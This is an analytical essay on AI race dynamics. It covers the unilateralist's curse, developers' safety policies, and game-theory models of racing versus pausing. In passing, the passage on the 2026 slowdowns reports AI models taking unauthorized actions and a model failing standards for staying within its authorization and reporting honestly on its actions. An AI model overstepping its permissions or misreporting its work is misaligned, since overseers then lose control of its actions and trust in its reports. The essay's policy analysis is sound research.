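In the model of the unilateralist's curse, one agent's action is enough to cause harm, whatever the others do. An optimistic AI developer could cause harm this way if its own model caused a catastrophe. People who worry about the pace of AI development usually expect a less direct effect, in which the optimist trains or releases a more capable model sooner and its more worried rivals speed up to keep up. The developer with the lowest risk estimate would then set the pace for everyone.

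The facts don't fit the simplest version of this claim, that the developer with the lowest risk estimate leads the field. LeCun has by far the lowest estimate on PauseAI's list, but Meta did not lead while he was its chief AI scientist. The list gives much higher estimates for leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have some of the strongest models. LeCun's estimate is weak evidence about Meta's own beliefs, because a chief scientist doesn't decide how fast a company builds. Still, a low risk estimate alone doesn't put a developer in the lead, which also takes talent, computing power and a conviction that the technology is worth the money.

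The curse may have partly taken effect before any of these companies trained a model, because people who thought building advanced AI was a mistake mostly didn't found companies to build it. Bostrom and colleagues make a related point about votes among capable agents, which exclude people who can't carry out an initiative only because they judged it harmful long ago and never developed the means. Even the pessimists among today's frontier developers judged the risk low enough for them to proceed.

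### How speed passes from one developer to another

A developer that falls behind can lose customers, staff, investment and influence over how governments handle AI. Amodei has said that American frontier companies are usually only a few months apart, according to *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. A six-week delay can therefore use up much of a lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

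OpenAI has twice publicly changed its plans because of a rival. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, Altman posted that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 did well on many benchmarks, he declared a "code red" and told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. Neither case shows an optimist setting the pace, since DeepSeek's risk estimate isn't public and the estimate from Google DeepMind's Legg is far from the lowest on PauseAI's list. OpenAI was reacting to what its rivals could do, and would presumably have reacted the same way whatever they believed about extinction.

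A worried developer can also set the pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says more bluntly that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and that this induces others to race too. Several safety researchers broke with the company in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that some of them accuse it of pushing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, where AI models build their own more capable successors.

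### Rivals in the developers' safety policies

Anthropic has written this reasoning into its own rules. Before February 2026, it had committed to keeping its models' risks at acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It then dropped its pledge to pause if capability far outstripped safety. According to Semafor, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

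The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, argues more fully that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would no longer be able to study safety. This is close to the claim about optimists, but developers with weak protections do not necessarily think the risk is small. They may be willing to accept a large risk, or be short of money. Anthropic writes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

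An appendix sets out when Anthropic would delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor near that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's own safety measures fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is near the frontier, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but doesn't commit to doing so.

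OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a similar clause, which allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This applied only if OpenAI publicly disclosed the change and judged that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Both policies let the least careful developer influence the others' standards, even unintentionally.

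### The slowdowns of 2026

If the most optimistic developer set the pace, the others should find it hard to slow down. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so, at least briefly. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Each company acted after its own models had taken unauthorized actions. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood that August to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, although the developers had no formal agreement.

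In late September, OpenAI held back its new flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, just before its developer conference. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) reports that the model had not met the company's standards for staying within its authorization and reporting openly on what it had done. Two months later, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model until at least January. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively.

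These episodes are too short to refute the claim. A developer with a lead of a few months can stop for several weeks without losing its place, so its rivals' reaction hardly matters. OpenAI also kept competing while Astra was on hold. It launched always-on agents called Dots and a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that cost a fifth as much as Astra and performed almost as well at coding and computer use.

But slowing down may hurt developers less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it announced its delay. The delay may have had little to do with that single morning's rise, because the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier and there were rumors that it had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Some bank analysts also called OpenAI's decision on Astra commercially sensible, because a data leak or a destructive accident could bring claims from customers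 and penalties from regulators.

Competition for staff can also spread caution. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and finds that those companies take much more interest in the practice after a few such conversations. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits. Even so, a developer that is popular with recruits can slow its rivals down as well as speed them up.

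### How far behind an optimist can be

An optimistic developer puts pressure on its rivals only if its models are close to theirs in capability. Researchers have measured this gap best for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index.

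The size of the gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public tests therefore probably understate the gap. The leading companies also have stronger models they haven't released, so their real lead is longer still. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, when Altman promised to bring releases forward.

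A developer four months behind can't take many customers who want the best model, so it has little power to hurry the leaders, but it does limit how long they can pause without losing their lead. If every closed developer paused and the best open-weight developers kept their current pace, the open-weight developers would catch up in about four months. It might take longer, because following is easier than leading and they would have fewer advances to learn from as the gap closed.

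The gap also reduces the number of developers whose errors matter. With $V^* = -1$ and independent errors, the chance of a mistaken act falls from 58 percent with five developers to 40 percent if only three are close enough to the frontier to matter.

### When developers make the same mistakes

Bostrom and colleagues' model assumes that errors are independent, but AI developers read the same papers, run similar tests and hire each other's staff. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic turned to the same outside evaluator, METR. If METR missed something, both companies would probably miss it.

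To allow for this, split each developer's error into a part $c$ that all developers share and a part $e_i$ of its own, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1:

$$d_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i$$

The number $\rho$ is the correlation between any two developers' errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). For an initiative with $V^* = -1$, a developer holds back if its error is below 1. Once we fix the shared part $c$, the remaining errors are independent, so the chance that all five hold back is a fifth power, as before. Averaging over all values of $c$ gives the chance that at least one acts:

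$$P = 1 - \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}\,c}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)^{5} \varphi(c)\,dc$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Numerical integration gives the middle column of the table. The right-hand column shows the chance of a mistake if the five acted together on their average estimate.

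| Correlation of errors | At least one of five acts | The five act on their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 15% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

At a correlation of 0.5, five developers are about as dangerous as three independent ones. The curse weakens only gradually as the correlation rises, and at 0.9 the five are still clearly more likely to make the mistake than a single developer. But a group decision also helps less at higher correlations, because averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. At a correlation of 1, the curse disappears and consulting the others has no benefit.

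Nobody has measured this correlation among real developers. The gap between LeCun's estimate and the others suggests it is well below 1. But agreement can be misleading. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90 percent of people take their opinion from the same guru. Their shared view looks like a broad consensus but provides about as much evidence as one person's opinion. Agreement among developers that all rely on the same few safety researchers would be similarly weak evidence.

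### Profit as a rival explanation

The agents Bostrom and colleagues describe care only about the common good, while AI developers also want to make money. In autumn 2026, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new financing at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic went public in November. Companies with so much at stake might race even if they all agreed about the risk. Ordinary competition would then explain the pace without any disagreement about risk. OpenAI's reactions to DeepSeek and Google fit this explanation at least as well as they fit the curse.

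The two explanations can both be true, and which one matters more depends on how strong the profit motive is. In the earlier example, five developers face a true risk of 30 percent, each builds if its own estimate is below 20 percent, and the chance that at least one builds is 58 percent. If the prospect of profit raises everyone's threshold to 25 percent, that chance rises to 84 percent. A developer still has to underestimate the risk to build, so profit has made the curse worse. If profit raises the threshold to 40 percent, a typical developer builds even with an accurate estimate. The curse no longer explains the decision to build, and bringing the estimates together would not prevent it.

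### Whether going faster does harm

If faster development is good for the world, everyone benefits when the most optimistic developer forces the pace. AI could bring better medicine and higher incomes, and a delay would postpone both. In the model, when five agents each decide alone, at least one almost always undertakes an initiative worth +1.

However, someone would have to be very sure that speed is good before relying on this. Suppose going faster is worth either +1 or −1. Five developers deciding by majority vote would be wrong about 3 percent of the time, whether speed is good or harmful. If each decides alone, at least one will go ahead more than half the time when speed is harmful. Letting each decide alone therefore gives a better result on average only if the chance that speed is good is above about 95 percent. If the harm could be extinction, the required confidence is even higher.

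Few frontier developers now express that much confidence. Amodei still thinks a full pause would be infeasible and undesirable, but he is convinced that the field must slow down to get through its most dangerous stretch safely. A developer can believe that AI is enormously beneficial and still think the next increase in speed is a mistake. The initiative here is the extra speed, which may have negative value even if AI as a whole has positive value.

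Unilateral acts have often turned out well in the past, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, which raises a broader doubt. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* therefore recommends arguing from specific harms rather than from a general suspicion of people who act alone. But it makes an exception for areas that call for particular caution, such as weapons technology. It argues that people in those areas already understand the dangers, so well-meaning unilateralists play at most a minor part.

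One of Bostrom and colleagues' own cases makes that exception less reassuring. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. Other physicists had probably made the same discovery and may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that the German threat was smaller than it had seemed and that the United States was more likely to use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether his decision to confide in colleagues was wrong. But Rotblat meant well and understood the danger of the weapon, and he still acted because he overestimated the German threat.

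The historical argument also doesn't clearly favor speed. The dissidents and mavericks the essay cites as support acted against what most people around them were doing. In an industry where nearly everyone is racing, a developer that stops may be the one following their example.

### Telling the curse from ordinary competition

The curse and ordinary competition predict different behavior when no developer has to fear a rival. Suppose a law stopped every frontier developer at once and nobody could gain customers by breaking it. A company that had raced only to keep up would welcome the law, but one that thought the risk was tiny would still want to go on, because it would see the law as delaying something valuable for no reason.

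Lobbying is the closest thing to this test so far. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei has since called for a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Companies caught in a race would ask for roughly these measures. But endorsing the development of tools requires little of a company, and OpenAI has also worked against proposals for mandatory audits.

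AI developers that want to slow down together have a legal reason not to say so. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit that accuses the four companies of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The lack of an open agreement therefore does not show that any developer prefers to race.

A better test would require developers to record their risk estimates before each major decision to train or release a model, including the event and period each estimate covers and what they expect their rivals to do. Researchers could then check whether the first to move was usually the developer with the lowest estimate, even among companies with similar finances and computing power, which would mean the unilateralist's curse was affecting the pace. If the first was instead usually the company with the most business to lose, whatever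 its estimate, competition would be enough to explain the pace.

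## When a pause holds among developers who agree on the risk

Asking whether a pause would hold if every developer had the same risk estimate helps show what disagreement about the risk adds to ordinary competition. Researchers have studied this question with game theory and reached conflicting results. In some models, a large enough shared risk makes a pause stable, but in another, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on anyone's decision.

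### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. A pause equilibrium is one in which all developers pause and none expects to gain by racing.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a small model to show what it takes for a pause to hold. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to safety. The first to build AGI gets a payoff $A$ and the other gets a smaller payoff $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to $x$. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by $c$, which represents the catastrophic risk.

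Suppose that $A$ is 10, $B$ is 2 and $x$ is 25 percent. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| Its own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if $c = 1$ | Payoff if $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |

When the shared cost is 1, accelerating pays better whatever the rival does. Both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual caution is not an equilibrium. When the cost is 3, a country does better to be cautious if its rival is cautious. Mutual caution is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual acceleration. This is an assurance game, in which each player wants to hold back if it is sure the other will. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the shared cost $c$ exceeds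 $(0.5-x)(A-B)$, which is 2 here.

In both columns, a country whose rival accelerates gains 2 by accelerating too. The shared loss doesn't affect that gain, because the country suffers it either way.

The leaders of two frontier developers have described something like an assurance game. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Amodei said he would prefer that as well (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to give the same answer, hoping the others would pause while it continued.

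An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how high the risk has to be for the game to change. Let winning the race with a safe AI be worth $W$, let doom cost $D$, and let $q$ be the chance that whoever builds the AI loses control of it. If nobody builds, nothing happens. Building while the rival holds back is then worth $(1-q)W - qD$, which is negative when

$$q > \frac{W}{W+D}$$

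The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at a 10 percent risk of doom if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1 percent risk if doom is 99 times as bad. The switching point does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival. The essay concludes that cooperation is possible by the AI companies' own stated estimates. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly conclude that states face a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma.

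This depends heavily on the ratio of $D$ to $W$, which is a matter of values as much as evidence. One commenter on the essay noted that a decision-maker who expects superintelligent AI to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. If winning were as good as doom is bad, the switch would come only at 50 percent.

### The first race model

Much of this research builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each of $n$ teams has a random capability $c$ between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$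 is the "enmity" between teams. When $e = 1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$. It would then get about $s-\Delta$ from winning, compared with $(1-e)s$ from letting the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if $s$ is above $\Delta/e$, so the leader settles on a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or on full safety if its lead exceeds the enmity. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent if the enmity is 1 and 60 percent if it is 0.5.

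All the teams agree about the risk and none wants a disaster, but they still run a very high risk of one. Knowing more about capabilities can raise that risk. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a $\mu$ of 1, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance rises to 67 percent if every team knows every team's capability, because a team that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

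Reducing the enmity would help, and firms could do this by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a commitment by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If firms pledged half, and valued those causes as highly as their own success, the effective enmity would halve and the leader could maintain twice the level of safety.

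Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so they can't respond when a rival slows down. Real developers can see a rival slow down and do the same, which might make a pause hold.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that can each choose, at any moment, a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed $g$, between 0 and 1, which raises the level of capability that is safe.

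There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below this safety threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time that a disaster permanently ends their profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold. It comes from existing capability, so firms that pause above the threshold remain in danger until the threshold rises to the leader's level.

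A firm's profit grows at a rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at $\alpha-\beta$. Firms discount future profit at a rate $r$. They care about the disaster only because it would end their profits. Cooperation would be easier if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

Suppose that both firms start exactly at the safety threshold. If both pace, by moving at speed $g$, they stay on the threshold and face no risk. Their profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$, so the value of pacing for ever, per unit of current profit, is

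$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

If both race, their profits grow at the full rate $\alpha-\beta$, but they rise above the threshold and may lose everything. A constant hazard $\lambda$ reduces the value of future profit in the same way as a higher discount rate, so racing is worth

$$R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}$$

Pacing is at least as good as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

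$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The left-hand side is the danger both firms avoid by slowing down together, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace $\lambda$ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising one does.

In one of their numerical cases, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1, $r$ is 3, $g$ is one half and the effective hazard is 0.9. Joint pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm, about 16 percent more than the 0.345 from joint racing, so both prefer it. The unit of time is arbitrary, so these rates are not necessarily as extreme as they look. If one unit is ten years, firms discount the future at 30 percent a year, racing raises their profits by 10 percent a year, and the hazard is about 9 percent a year.

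### Why firms that prefer pacing may still race

The inequality compares two outcomes. To determine which one will happen, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race. They compare a racing strategy, under which a firm always goes at full speed, with a pacing strategy. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may slow down or pause to let it. Once the firms are level, they pause until safety catches up and then pace together, unless they are too far above the threshold for waiting to be worthwhile.

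| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ to $(1-g)\alpha$ | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is also the point where joint pacing starts to beat joint racing. Below it, either firm gains by breaking a pacing agreement. A firm that races alone from the threshold faces the same hazard as if both were racing, because the leader's capability determines the risk. It also earns at least as much, since its rival can't be ahead of it. It therefore gets at least $R$ by racing, whatever the rival does, and won't pace if $P$ is smaller.

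The upper cutoff instead assumes that the rival races whatever happens. A firm that slows down alone gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ of growth. When both firms slow down, each gives up a net $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, because it also avoids some of the harm from its rival's growth. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is greater.

At a hazard of 0.9, the example lies between the two cutoffs. It is an assurance game, in which firms that would both rather pace can still end up racing. Suppose one firm is on the threshold with a small lead of 0.1, and slows to the pace of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing and the leader then races too, Fudenberg and Koh find that the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing all along. By the same formulas, it would get 0.370 if the rival paced with it after catching up. The possible gain is nearly five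 times the possible loss, so the leader should slow down if it thinks the chance of its rival pacing too is above about 17 percent.

A threat to race can also sustain pacing. Under a grim trigger strategy, both firms pace until either breaks the agreement, and then both race forever. The threat is believable only if each firm would want to race once the other had started. This condition holds if the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms can then sustain permanent pacing if and only if both prefer it to joint racing.

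Waiting may no longer be worthwhile for firms that have already raced well past the safety threshold. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the formulas imply that these firms should wait for safety to catch up only if that would take less than about 0.12 units of time, or 15 months if a unit is ten years. A longer wait would sacrifice too much growth while the danger continued.

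With faster safety research, developers give up less by pacing. If $g$ rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and at a constant hazard of 0.9 only pacing would be an equilibrium. But if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous. In one version of the model with such a hazard, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

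Cooperation can also weaken as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds are likely to remain in which a country could be punished for accelerating. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose their pace again each round until one of them builds AGI. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the profits from ordinary AI in the meantime matter more, and these can be higher at the cautious pace. In the earlier example with a shared cost of 1, suppose each country picks one pace and keeps it. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, mutual caution is stable as long as the cautious pace earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 1 more.

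### What rivals can see

So far, each firm has known exactly how capable its rival is. But a rival with unreleased models could be racing in secret. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay $L$ between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see only deployed models, and profits and risk also begin at deployment.

A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race for a time $L$ before anyone notices. By then it has a lead of $L(1-g)$, which it keeps even if its rival immediately starts racing. The longer this detection delay, the more a firm gains by cheating. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any delay, and at or above the upper cutoff, it can hold at any delay. Between the two, it holds only if the delay is short enough.

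The longest tolerable delay depends on how strongly the firms prefer pacing. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, it is about 0.6 units of time, or six years if a unit is ten years. No developer could keep a model hidden for that long. At a hazard of 0.6, closer to the lower cutoff, the limit falls to about ten months, and at 0.55 it falls to about five months. Hidden progress therefore threatens a pause most when the firms only narrowly prefer pacing. Developers would shorten the delay by revealing internal progress before deployment, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

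This is nearly the opposite of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where more information raised the risk. In that model, teams could use the information only to learn how close their rivals were. Firms that move repeatedly can also use it to check whether a rival has slowed down, and respond if it hasn't.

Visibility matters even more in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model in which stopping is permanent. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends by a certain point in every equilibrium. Past that point, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, so either firm can end the race by stopping first. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops first falls behind for too long, so both firms racing forever becomes an equilibrium.

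Firms also need some trust in each other. If each thinks it fairly likely that its rival would not stop under any circumstances, every equilibrium in that model ends in disaster, even if both would have been willing to stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

In all these models of pausing, a greater shared danger makes cooperation easier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion. It models two players that are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the AGI is safe, $V$ its value, $S$ the follower's share of that value, $I$ the cost of deployment and $D$ the damage that a catastrophe would do to each player. The leader's payoff is

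$$(1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

and the follower's is

$$S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The expected damage, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same in both, so it disappears when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

and $D$ doesn't appear in this condition at all.

Suppose the winner takes everything, the AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each player 200. Each player would rather deploy first than follow if the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the AGI is worth more than 62.5. The paper calls the range between those two values the "suicide region". At a value of 50, for instance, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 40, so each player hurries to lead. If a catastrophe would cost each player 1,000 instead, the expected losses at that value are 170 and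 200. Leading is still better by 30, and the suicide region extends up to 262.5.

The risk of catastrophe cancels out because the follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys. Waiting doesn't prevent or delay the catastrophe, so it affects only who gets the prize. The paper acknowledges this in its comparison with the work of Abraham and colleagues, in which countries choose before the race has begun. The paper instead treats the opponent's acceleration as the default, not as something a player could deter. This amounts to looking only at the two rows of the payoff table above in which the rival accelerates, where the shared loss made no difference either.

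The paper's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much depends on this assumption. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so the damage from a war counts only against striking. With the same numbers, the prize from a first strike would have to exceed 62.5 for striking to be worthwhile, and that threshold rises with the damage.

Even when a rival is sure to deploy eventually, $D$ cancels only if the rival deploys without delay. The paper assumes that AGI becomes safer the longer safety research continues, so if one player's restraint postponed the first deployment by a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall and $D$ would matter again. Similarly, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down gains some safe time before its rival catches up, so a high enough hazard makes slowing down worthwhile even against a rival that never slows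 down.

So the suicide region describes the last stage of a race, when a rival is ready to deploy and nothing can stop it. It fits less well when developers are months apart and can see much of what the others are doing. The paper also predicts that "warning shots", disasters that people survive, won't slow the race unless they change the payoffs. The brief slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents of summer 2026 count somewhat against that prediction, but each company had private reasons to avoid another incident.

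Private costs are one of the paper's two remedies. A developer would have to post a large sum before deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Because only the leader would pay, this cost wouldn't cancel out. To match the choice a planner would make for both players, the sum would have to be twice $D$. The paper acknowledges that nobody could afford this when $D$ is the cost of global ruin. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example with damage of 200, guaranteeing the follower about 44 percent of the AGI's value would be enough.

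### Leaders and laggards

Most of these models treat the players as equals, but a leader and a laggard may want different things from a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, both states, that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and a moratorium. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it can be built safely.

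A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. One that loses to a safe rival gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of the AI, both states lose $C$. The safety level $s$ is the winner's chance of keeping control, which is 0.85 if it raced and 1 if it paused. Racing improves a state's chance of winning. The size of that boost is $B = (1-s)/\sigma$, where $s$ is 0.85 and $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about the technology.

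Each state has two thresholds. If its rival pauses, it prefers to pause when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,q - 1$$

and if its rival races, it still prefers to pause when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)\,q - 1$$

Here $q$ is the *rival's* chance of winning if both make the same choice. It is small for the frontrunner and large for the laggard, so the laggard needs to fear a catastrophe more than the frontrunner does before it will pause.

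The four thresholds define four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, which is an assurance game, either both race or both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table shows how large $C$ has to be for each, if the winner takes everything and $\sigma$ is 0.1. A value of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

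| Frontrunner's chance of winning at equal effort | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A frontrunner with a long lead may be willing to pause even if its rival doesn't, but its restraint gives the laggard a better chance of winning. In the last row, the laggard's chance is 12 percent if both pause and 38 percent if it races alone. A pause among unequal developers can therefore fail even when the leader is willing to go first. A smaller advantage from winning makes pausing easier. So does more uncertainty about the technology, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances.

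These thresholds are fairly low. With no lead and a 15 percent risk, a mutual pause is stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At the same risk, the formula in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a threshold of 5.7. The gap comes mostly from different assumptions about what follows a pause. In the essay, nobody ever builds the AI. In Roussel and colleagues' model, somebody eventually builds it safely, so a state that pauses keeps its chance of winning. A pause with a believable plan for resuming should therefore be easier to sustain than a permanent ban.

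Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government thinks the cost is several times the value of winning. The model also includes only two states, each choosing once, and assumes that both assign the same cost to catastrophe.

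That last assumption matters only if the cost affects what players do. If the suicide region is the right model, one developer could put the damage at 200 and its rival at 1,000, and both would still deploy as soon as the AGI was worth more than 12.5. Getting them to agree on the damage would not change what either does. If Fudenberg and Koh's threshold model is more accurate, whether a pause can hold depends on the size of the danger, and one dissenter can break it. In their example, a developer that put the hazard at 0.4 would expect to gain by racing from the threshold, even if its rival put it at 0.9 and was ready to pace.

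## How disagreement about the risk breaks a pause

An optimistic developer can break a pause that the others would keep. A simple game between two invented developers, A and B, shows how this happens and what might prevent it. The numbers are illustrative.

### A game between an optimist and a pessimist

Each developer chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or pause. If both pause, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both race, each gets 60, which is more than if both pause because the benefits of AI arrive sooner. A catastrophe can happen only if at least one of them races, and it leaves both with 0.

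A and B agree about these payoffs but disagree about the risk. A puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if one developer races and 15 percent if both do. B puts these chances at 60 and 70 percent. Each developer calculates its expected payoff by multiplying the payoff by its own estimate of the chance that no catastrophe happens. A expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 from racing alone, while B expects 0.4 × 100 = 40.

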